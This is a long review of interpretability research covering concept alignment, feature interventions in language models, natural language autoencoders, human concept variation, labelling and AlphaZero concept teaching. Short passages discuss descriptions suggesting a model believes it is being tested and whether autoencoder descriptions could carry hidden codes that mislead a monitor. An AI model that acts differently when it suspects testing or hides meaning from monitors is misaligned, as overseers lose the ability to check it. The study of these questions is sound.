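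Image classifiers have done rather badly on the second condition. Freiesleben cites a follow-up to network dissection in which Zhou and others removed individual units, with little effect on overall accuracy. Performance on the class most affected fell by only about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. One network had up to 37 units that matched "airplane", and Freiesleben infers that removing all of them would probably make little difference.

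That last inference is doubtful. Units can back one another up, so each may look dispensable when removed alone even if the group is essential. Freiesleben's definition can handle such cases, because a "part" may be any combination of units, but researchers would have to remove whole groups to find out. His evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that networks store each concept in a single unit, which is his main target, than against the claim that they have human concepts at all.

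The test has had clearer success in language models. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by Lindsey and others, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They could predict the new answer from the label, which would have been unlikely if the label were wrong. The features belonged to a second network trained to imitate the original, but the answer came from the original model, so a bad imitation would probably have made the prediction fail. Such checks take a lot of work for each prompt.

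As with the refusal direction, a successful intervention shows that a component can change the behaviour, but it does not show that the model normally works this way. Joshi and colleagues add that other components might also be able to change the behaviour.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined whether researchers' wording matches their evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and graded each claim twice on a scale based on Pearl's three questions, which concern seeing, doing and what would have happened otherwise. One grade was for the kind of evidence the method could provide, the other for the kind the wording implied. "Correlates with" received the lowest grade, "causally affects" the middle one, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" the highest. If a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes"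 gender, its wording would be two grades above its evidence.

Of the 185 claims with a grade for their method, 99 (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent) could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. One other claim was conceptual and had no such grade. The gap between claim and evidence was one grade for 76 of the 99 claims and two grades for 23. For 12 claims, the gap rested only on conventional phrasing, such as the "the" in "the circuit". Treating those as acceptable lowers the share to 47.0 percent.

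Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of grades under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then graded the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method, 0.56 for both the wording and the gap between method and wording, and 0.11 for the annotators' confidence. The wording grades fell short of the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording grade to only 34 percent of the claims. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9 percent of claims instead of 53.5 percent.

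The study's results also depend a good deal on how it treats the word "encodes". The instructions to the annotators put the word in the highest grade, but a checklist at the end of the study requires only evidence of an association for the claim "X encodes Y". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use the word to mean "can be decoded from". The annotators also graded "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study is decent evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as proof that the field's findings are unreliable.

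### From activations to sentences and back

Labels for single features are usually a word or a phrase. A newer method from Anthropic produces whole paragraphs about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system built from modified copies of the language model under study. It works as follows:

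1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token in one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where the vector for an ordinary token would go. It then writes a description of h in a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and produces its own estimate, ĥ.
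4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to closer estimates.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. During the main training, they penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries.

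The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for three Claude models.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

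The descriptions also contain many made-up claims. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives their figures for Opus 4.6 as 64 percent for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

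Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the assertions in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. Yet a language model given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three models, invented claims and bad writing became more common as reconstruction improved.

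One of their examples suggests how a description can be both useful and wrong. The text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then refers to Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It correctly identifies the topic as a person's real name but gets every name wrong. However, a claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. For example, a correct report that Opus 4.6 represented its user as Russian would also have counted as unsupported.

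### Does a good reconstruction show that the words are true?

*Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's introduction to the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful and state that nothing in the training objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adding that the model is "deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not either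 claim was true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that this penalty is small. A reconstructor could use a description to pick out the right activation from 40 candidates 95 percent of the time, and it did just as well after the researchers falsified one of the description's claims. The false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while using a different activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees.

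The reason is that a false detail tends to move the estimate almost at right angles to the existing error. Suppose that error has a length of 0.5 and the false detail moves the estimate by 0.05 at a right angle to it. The new error is √(0.5² + 0.05²), or about 0.502. This shift is one-tenth as large as the original error but increases the total by only about half a percent, so training penalizes it only weakly.

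The two copies might also develop a private code, in which words no longer carry their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently doesn't depend on exact wording. But a false claim is still false after translation, so these tests cannot detect a code in which a particular false claim regularly stands for a particular kind of activation.

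Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in artificial data where the truth was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false words. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored those words but still responded to the true ones, which suggests that the false words had meaning only for the pair trained together. Dingeto did not find such a code in a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2 percent detectably changed the reconstruction when reversed. This is a lower bound, since a similar check on a topic known to be present detected it only 28 percent of the time. The reconstruction survived paraphrase but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

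*How robust are natural language autoencoders* goes further and starts training from false descriptions. The researchers asked Claude to write nonsense related to each text instead of a sensible summary, then trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from sensible summaries, though only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent. But Claude's nonsense usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the score. An autoencoder prepared only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents, so the effect may be weaker in larger systems. Training did remove some useless text. In another run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every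 starting description, and it disappeared within 100 steps.

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to tell one activation from another. Together with the paraphrase tests, it suggests that words about the general theme keep roughly their ordinary meaning. It is poor evidence that any single sentence is accurate. It provides hardly any evidence for statements about the model's reasons, because the tests above mostly check claims about the text.

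Those statements need independent checks, such as interventions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another case, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd ones.

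These results show that the content of the edited words affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence of what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could instead be a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, because either would respond to the edit in the same way.

The same difficulty arises when a description indicates that a model believes it is being tested. Such descriptions appear more often in tests than in ordinary use, and they tend to become less common when researchers make the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that they reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. But the pattern would be the same if the model's internal state registered only that the prompts looked artificial, and nobody can observe the model's belief directly to check which description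 is faithful.

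## Variation, vagueness and dependence among human concepts

Tests of a description, like the definition of alignment, rely on the reader's concepts as a fixed standard. For example, painting a large red toy blue can disprove the description "it rejects large toys" only if people agree that the toy is large. But people mean different things by the same word, many concepts have vague boundaries, and some are hard to separate from one another even in perception. Other sets of concepts may also fit the same evidence. Even a concept that never varied would be unusable as a standard if labelling examples of it were too expensive.

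### How much people differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Richard Nixon. Each participant then saw all 36 possible pairs of nine other animals or politicians, each pair twice, and chose which of the two was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. With every answer, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

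People repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues then grouped them with a statistical model that does not fix the number of groups beforehand. The model adds a group only if it explains the answers well enough, allowing for how often people contradict themselves. With up to about 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues then estimated that the wider population has roughly 5 to 50 versions per word, using a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

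The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14 to 70 percent for animals and from 13 to 33 percent for politicians. Participants had little idea how many others shared their answers. They guessed about two thirds whether the actual share was almost zero or 80 percent, and their guesses rose only when agreement was nearly complete.

In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others judged whether the adjectives applied. The model found 6 to 11 groups per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

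This is good evidence that people differ, but weaker evidence about how many meanings a word has. The model sorts people into separate groups even if they differ only by degrees, for instance in how much weight they give to habitat rather than anatomy. Marti and colleagues also report an average reliability between participants of 50 percent, with a range from 33 to 62, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This is puzzling, because with only two possible answers, random pairs agree at least half the time. If 70 percent of people choose the penguin, a pair agrees with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. The 33 percent figure must measure something else, perhaps agreement beyond chance, so people may agree more often than Marti and colleagues conclude.

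People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still agree on which birds are penguins. They could all use the name "penguin" for a latent variable that is high for penguins and low for everything else, although they might draw different inferences from the name. It is harder to agree on which variable to call "graceful", because people disagree about which animals are graceful.

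Marconato and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that people can often communicate without fully agreeing on what words mean, but the experiments didn't test communication. Marti and colleagues instead say that unnoticed differences in meaning may help explain why people talk past each other in political debates.

### What remains of a public standard

Because concepts vary between people, interpretability is usually defined relative to a person. An explanation that uses "intraepithelial" may be interpretable to a doctor but not to her patient, without either of them being mistaken. Interpretability is still not arbitrary, because anyone who has a person's labels can check how well a variable matches that person's concept.

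But this reply makes "this model is interpretable" an incomplete statement unless we specify whose concepts we mean, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic model can't test it against the vocabulary of every patient. Requiring only that the concepts be human helps little. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so a concept known to a dozen specialists counts as much as "red" does. The stock of concepts also changes. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives the example of the mobile phone, a concept that nobody had a century ago.

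A hospital could instead publish definitions. Holmberg and colleagues recommend explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an imprecise concept with a similar one that is more exact, more fruitful and simpler. For example, the hospital might define "fever" as a temperature of at least 38°C and test the model's variable against thermometer readings. Courts sometimes have to settle meanings too, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court followed ordinary usage instead of botany and ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes.

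Published definitions give auditors something to test, but they also require readers to learn what the words mean in this particular model. The guesses in Marti and colleagues' experiment suggest that many readers won't see the need, because someone who assumes that everybody means the same thing by "fever" has no reason to look it up. A public standard of interpretability therefore needs evidence about the model and evidence that the people who will use the explanations understand the terms as defined.

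### Borderline cases

Some disagreements are only about a concept's boundary. Marti and colleagues describe the linguist William Labov's finding that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width, and disagree more about unusual vessels than typical ones.

Even individual participants in the similarity experiment were inconsistent, contradicting themselves on 12 percent of the repeated questions. Suppose each person has a settled opinion on every question but accidentally gives the wrong answer with probability e. Their two answers to a repeated question then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 0.12 when e is about 0.064. A model that captured a person's opinions perfectly would therefore match only about 94 percent of their answers, so it makes no sense to demand a closer match.

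Vagueness does less harm if a variable only has to put things in order. Two people who disagree about where "bowl" begins may agree that one vessel is more bowl-like than another. Under Barbiero and colleagues' order-based definition, a variable has to preserve such rankings, and pairs that a person ranks equally impose no condition. The boundary still matters when an explanation treats the concept as yes-or-no, as concept bottleneck models often do. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected graded labels for bird photographs, some from several annotators per image. In its experiments, concept bottleneck models handled corrections poorly when the people making them were unsure.

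### Concepts that come in groups

In its simplest form, alignment requires each variable to respond to one concept, but people cannot always separate their own concepts this way. In the 1970s the psychologist Wendell Garner studied this with sorting tasks. When people sort coloured cards by brightness as fast as they can, they slow down if saturation, the vividness of the colour, varies at random from card to card, even though they are trying to ignore it. They speed up if saturation varies in step with brightness. Garner called such dimensions *integral*, and hue, saturation and brightness are the standard example. Size and colour are *separable*, because people can sort by one with little interference from the other.

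Similarity judgements also differ between integral and separable dimensions. Suppose two objects differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another. If the dimensions are integral, the difference people perceive is close to the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. If they are separable, it is closer to the sum, 7. Rotating the axes by 45° changes the two differences to 4.95 and 0.71. The straight-line distance is still 5, but the sum drops to 5.66. Similarity judgements can therefore reveal which axes people use when the dimensions are separable, but not when they are integral, for the same reason that a round cloud of Gaussian data does not reveal its axes.

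If the person interpreting a representation has trouble separating saturation from brightness, it makes little sense to require a separate latent variable for each. Block-wise alignment avoids this requirement by letting the name "colour" apply to a group of variables.

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on Garner's distinction. He calls a set of integral dimensions a domain if it is separable from all other dimensions. Colour is one domain and size another. A natural property is a convex region of a domain, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is also red. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, with information about how those regions correlate.

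Regions of this kind arise if people remember a typical example of each colour and give a new shade the name of the nearest example. Borderline shades are then about equally far from two examples. People who have learned from different examples will draw the boundaries in different places, even if their spaces have the same dimensions.

Domains also suggest a way to decide which concepts may share a block, a question that Marconato and colleagues left open. If changes in the colour of the sky don't slow people down when they sort pictures by the shape of a nose, the two concepts belong in separate blocks. A researcher could run this test without a theory of "semantic compatibility".

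The test suits things people can see or hear, but it is hard to imagine a card-sorting task for "creditworthy". It also does not cover dependence outside perception. Readers can easily distinguish profession from gender, for example, but the two are correlated in the biographies that Naowarat and colleagues used. Blocks also make explanations coarser. A reader told only that "colour affected the decision" cannot know whether the model favoured red or blue. To recover that detail, someone has to mark out a region for "red" within the block and check that the reader would draw it in roughly the same place.

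### Green and grue

Even when people agree on a concept and apply it consistently, a philosopher might ask why it should be the standard. Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word *grue*. Taking the start of 2050 as an arbitrary cutoff, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the cutoff.

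Goodman introduced *bleen*, which swaps the two colours in "grue", to answer the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would mention a date. Colour and A xor B are symmetric in the same way in the coin example.

The same problem can arise with a trained encoder. If all the labelled pictures come from one hospital, a variable that tracks tumour size there but something else elsewhere will match every label. This happened with the dSprites encoder trained only on centred sprites, whose variables for shape and size could also respond to position once the sprites moved.

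Goodman's own solution relied on habit. "Green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in far more predictions than "grue". Gärdenfors replies that "grue" involves two domains, colour and time, and so isn't a natural property. His answer works for anyone who shares our domains, but it doesn't explain why those domains are the right ones.

Others appeal to *natural kinds*, categories that exist independently of human goals. Chemical elements are the usual example. Samples of gold share many properties besides those used to classify them, which is why predictions about gold tend to succeed. Willard Van Orman Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that natural selection has shaped our innate sense of similarity to support useful predictions. But the similarities that were useful to our ancestors may not match natural kinds. Quine observed that colour dominates our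 innate sense of similarity but matters little in fundamental physics.

Freiesleben also mentions that if networks trained only to predict arrive at the same kinds as people do, people may have acquired those kinds by solving prediction problems too, without any innate ability to find them. This leaves open whether networks do arrive at the same kinds.

A convention is often good enough for communication, because speakers only need to extend a word to new cases in the same way. The tomato ruling required importers and customs officers to agree on how to apply the word "vegetable", whether or not tomatoes are vegetables in any deep sense. People mostly extend words in the same way without effort, because they share a biology and much of their upbringing. A network shares neither, so its agreement with people on the labelled examples is weaker evidence that it will agree on the next case than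 the same agreement between two people would be. Testing the network under conditions that the labels did not cover, such as on pictures from a second hospital, gives stronger evidence.

Natural kinds matter more when readers will infer things that the label doesn't state. A community could agree to call whales "fish" and use the word consistently, but a newcomer who concluded from this that whales breathe through gills would be wrong.

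### What a word refers to

Quine also doubted whether behaviour can settle what a word means. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to translate "the same", and he can make any of the candidates fit the answers by translating that phrase differently.

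*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* raises the related question of what makes a network's internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. These examples are easier than Quine's because some objects fit one description but not another. A porcelain cat is cat-shaped but isn't a cat, so a researcher can show the network one and learn something about which description fits the state. No such test can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is one there is the other.

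Alignment is defined entirely by how variables change when concepts do, so it can't distinguish between candidate concepts that always change together. This hardly matters for most readers, because if two candidates lead to the same expectations about the model in every situation, choosing the wrong one won't lead to a wrong prediction. The practical danger comes from candidates that differ only in situations nobody has tried, as "green" and "grue" do.

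Researchers who study networks can see and change what happens inside them, which gives them evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. This evidence rules out more interpretations, but it doesn't guarantee that only one is left. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes work by Harding, who used philosophical theories of representation to set conditions for claims about what a network represents. The conditions concern the choice of classifiers and interventions. Harding argues that one popular method, which repeatedly removes the directions that predict a concept, can't distinguish the intended concept from a confounding one.

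### How many labelled examples are needed?

All these tests need people to label examples using their concepts, which costs money. Marconato and colleagues argue that alignment saves labels, because learning n yes-or-no concepts can take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples if the code is arbitrary, but about n interventions if the variables are aligned.

The first figure is right for a completely arbitrary code, because knowing the codes for some combinations of concepts reveals nothing about the rest, except that the last one follows by elimination. Marconato and colleagues explain the figure as what is needed to find the correct permutation. This explanation holds only if the permutation is of the 2ⁿ combinations. Finding an unknown order of the variables is a much smaller problem.

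Few encoders are completely arbitrary, however. The pair s + h and h is not aligned with size and hue, but anyone who assumes the mixing is linear can undo it with three labelled examples. Without noise, twenty variables mixed linearly would take 21 examples. The number of examples needed grows exponentially when nothing is known about how the code works, but this need not be the case for a misaligned code.

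Matching n aligned variables to their concepts can take fewer than n interventions. Suppose someone can produce pictures with any combination of 20 concepts. She gives each concept a different five-digit binary number, which is possible because there are 32 such numbers. Starting from a reference picture, she makes five more, and in the kth picture she changes exactly those concepts whose kth digit is 1. She can then work out the number of a variable's concept, because its kth digit is 1 only if the variable changes in the kth picture. These six pictures are enough to match every variable, without changing the 20 concepts one at a time.

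She may not need to intervene. If the concepts vary independently and each is present in half the pictures, 15 random labelled pictures have about a 99 percent chance of distinguishing all 20. Correlated concepts require more examples. In the toy collection, size and redness agree 90 percent of the time, so it takes 44 random toys to have a 99 percent chance of seeing them differ. If two concepts never differ in the data, more labels won't help, and somebody has to intervene.

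*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves a more general result. It assumes that the learned variables already match the concepts up to order and a separate change of scale for each. The method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that favours relying on only one. It needs no interventions, and the number of labelled examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The proof requires correlations between variables to be below about 0.07, but the method also worked with higher correlations in simulations.

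The table gives the share of variables that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong concept. The first two rows are for artificial data with ten factors, and the third is for images of three-dimensional objects. The last column shows how much of a concept's variation the correctly paired variable could predict.

| Encoder | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | Variation predicted, 1,000 labels |
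|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 27% |
| CITRIS-VAE (images) | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 43% |

A hundred labelled examples helped a lot when the encoder had separated the factors well, and much less when it hadn't. The bottom row also shows that a variable can be named correctly and still account for less than half of the variation in its concept.

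So matching variables to concepts takes few labels if the variables are nearly aligned to begin with. But to get them to that point, methods that recover causal factors usually need about as many data sets, each collected under different conditions, as there are latent dimensions, according to *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. Matching with few labels also assumes alignment and does not establish it.

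### Who supplies the labels

Labels usually come from crowd workers. Marconato and colleagues point out that these workers can't label medical images reliably. Combining workers' answers can also produce a concept that none of them holds. Suppose one worker calls a box "big" if it is tall, another if it is wide and a third if it is heavy. If the three properties are independent and each applies to half the boxes, the majority vote agrees with each worker on 75 percent of the boxes. But under the majority vote, "big" means having at least two of the three properties, which isn't what any of the workers means by it. A variable that matched these labels perfectly would violate the one-concept condition for all three workers.

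Labels can also be consistent and still describe the wrong thing. In the bird collection, the standard labels apply to a whole species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that they matched annotators' original labels for individual photographs only 82 to 84 percent of the time. The agreement was almost the same when only labels the annotators were certain about were included, so annotator uncertainty does not explain the mismatch.

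Changing the training objective can reduce the damage from bad labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) corrupted bird labels at random, with a probability of 10 percent where the annotator had been most confident and a higher probability elsewhere. A concept bottleneck model trained in the standard way then identified 73 percent of the birds correctly, while one trained with an objective designed to tolerate wrong labels identified 79 percent. This approach helps with random mistakes but can't help with labels that consistently express somebody else's concept.

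The cheapest source of concept labels is another model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole et al., 2025) compared labels from three vision-language models with the reference labels of three datasets. For birds, the best model had a precision of 97 percent (the share of concepts it marked as present that were present) and a recall of 90 percent (the share of present concepts it found). For celebrity faces, the best figures were 69 and 67 percent. For simple computer-drawn shapes, the model the paper rated best reached only about 30 percent on both measures, probably because the images looked unlike its training data.

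The performance of classifiers built on such labels often hid the problem. On the drawn shapes, one classifier detected a red pill almost as well as a model trained on the reference labels (0.96 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but its concept scores had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.31 against 0.99. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 0.31 would normally mean that the scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent, so the figures are safer for ranking the methods than for judging any one of them. The labelling models were also fairly small, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better.

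People differ in what they mean by a concept, and more accurate labellers would not change that. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels gathered from online sources or language models may leave out a concept the reader needs, or blend several people's meanings into one. A language model that labels pictures as "graceful" has to follow somebody's idea of grace, which may not be the reader's.

Combining experts' labels with a model's output looks more promising. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-and-text model only to measure how similar pictures are. Experts label a small share of the pictures, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends those labels to similar pictures and estimates the uncertainty of the results. With labels on as little as 1 percent of the data, this produced more accurate concepts than using the model's own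 labels. The uncertainty estimates also help choose which concepts to ask the experts about next.

The small set of labels could come from the person who will read the explanations. Marconato and colleagues suggest something similar: a model could first learn from generic labels and then adjust to a few of hers, or she could label only the concepts that match her own worst. The second option requires estimating how well each concept matches before she has labelled it, and they leave open how to do that.

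## Machine concepts that people do not have

Labels can only record concepts that somebody already has. If a model relies on a distinction that no person makes, no labelled example will express it. A test of alignment will then either miss the variable that tracks the distinction or count it as uninterpretable. This may be the most serious objection to a human standard, because it would remain even with accurate labels, stable concepts and perfect tests. Even then, an explanation in the reader's own terms would leave out part of what the model does.

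In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google, represented human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, a diagram that *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces. A machine concept is a distinction that a model's internal variables track and that affects its output. Most interpretability research has explored the overlap, which can be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the overlap is smaller than it looks, because even a concept that seems shared, such as sentiment, would probably differ on close inspection.

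The objection concerns concepts that the machine has and people do not, and these may be of very different kinds. Some may be unnamed but learnable. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn to tell them apart although English calls both "blue". Others may be describable only at length, as "house" would be if English had no word for it. Still others may be variables that researchers can locate, measure and change with predictable effects, although nobody can say what they stand for. People can be taught the unnamed concepts, and a new word can replace a long description. Only variables that remain indescribable after every effort to learn them would put part of a model permanently outside a human standard.

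### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that the machine has but people lack, and to teach them to people. Chess suits this purpose because centuries of play have left a good record of what people know about the game.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search procedure that explores what might follow. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction v in the network's activations. They looked for concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves:

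1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart (enough for the stronger one to score about 61 percent against the weaker), and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. What separates the versions is something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search rated best and several lines that it rated worse.
3. They looked for the direction v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one. (In practice the left side needs to exceed the right by some margin, since v = 0 would otherwise qualify.) If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

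Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero, which is meant to strip out irrelevant information.

They searched two late layers, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. In the other, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves were about equally varied, spanning 728 directions at the input for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

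Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first, teachability, tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. This student was the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test positions were also random. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

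The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining v as a weighted sum of k basic directions, once with directions taken from human games and once with directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

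The novelty score shows that a pattern is less well represented in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still have the concept, because a player can understand a plan and avoid it as too slow or too risky. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to exploit an opponent's limited time and energy, while AlphaZero trains to play optimally.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts and first solved four puzzles for each concept. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

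| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The fourth player's final score may be a misprint, since an earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives it as 44 percent, which fits 7 of 16.

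Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error looks too small. If eight concepts went up and two went down, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. A gain of 0.85 would still be more than two and a half times that minimum. The evidence looks weaker under a cruder test that counts only how many concepts went up or down. If the teaching had no effect, at least eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed would still go up by chance about 5 percent of the time.

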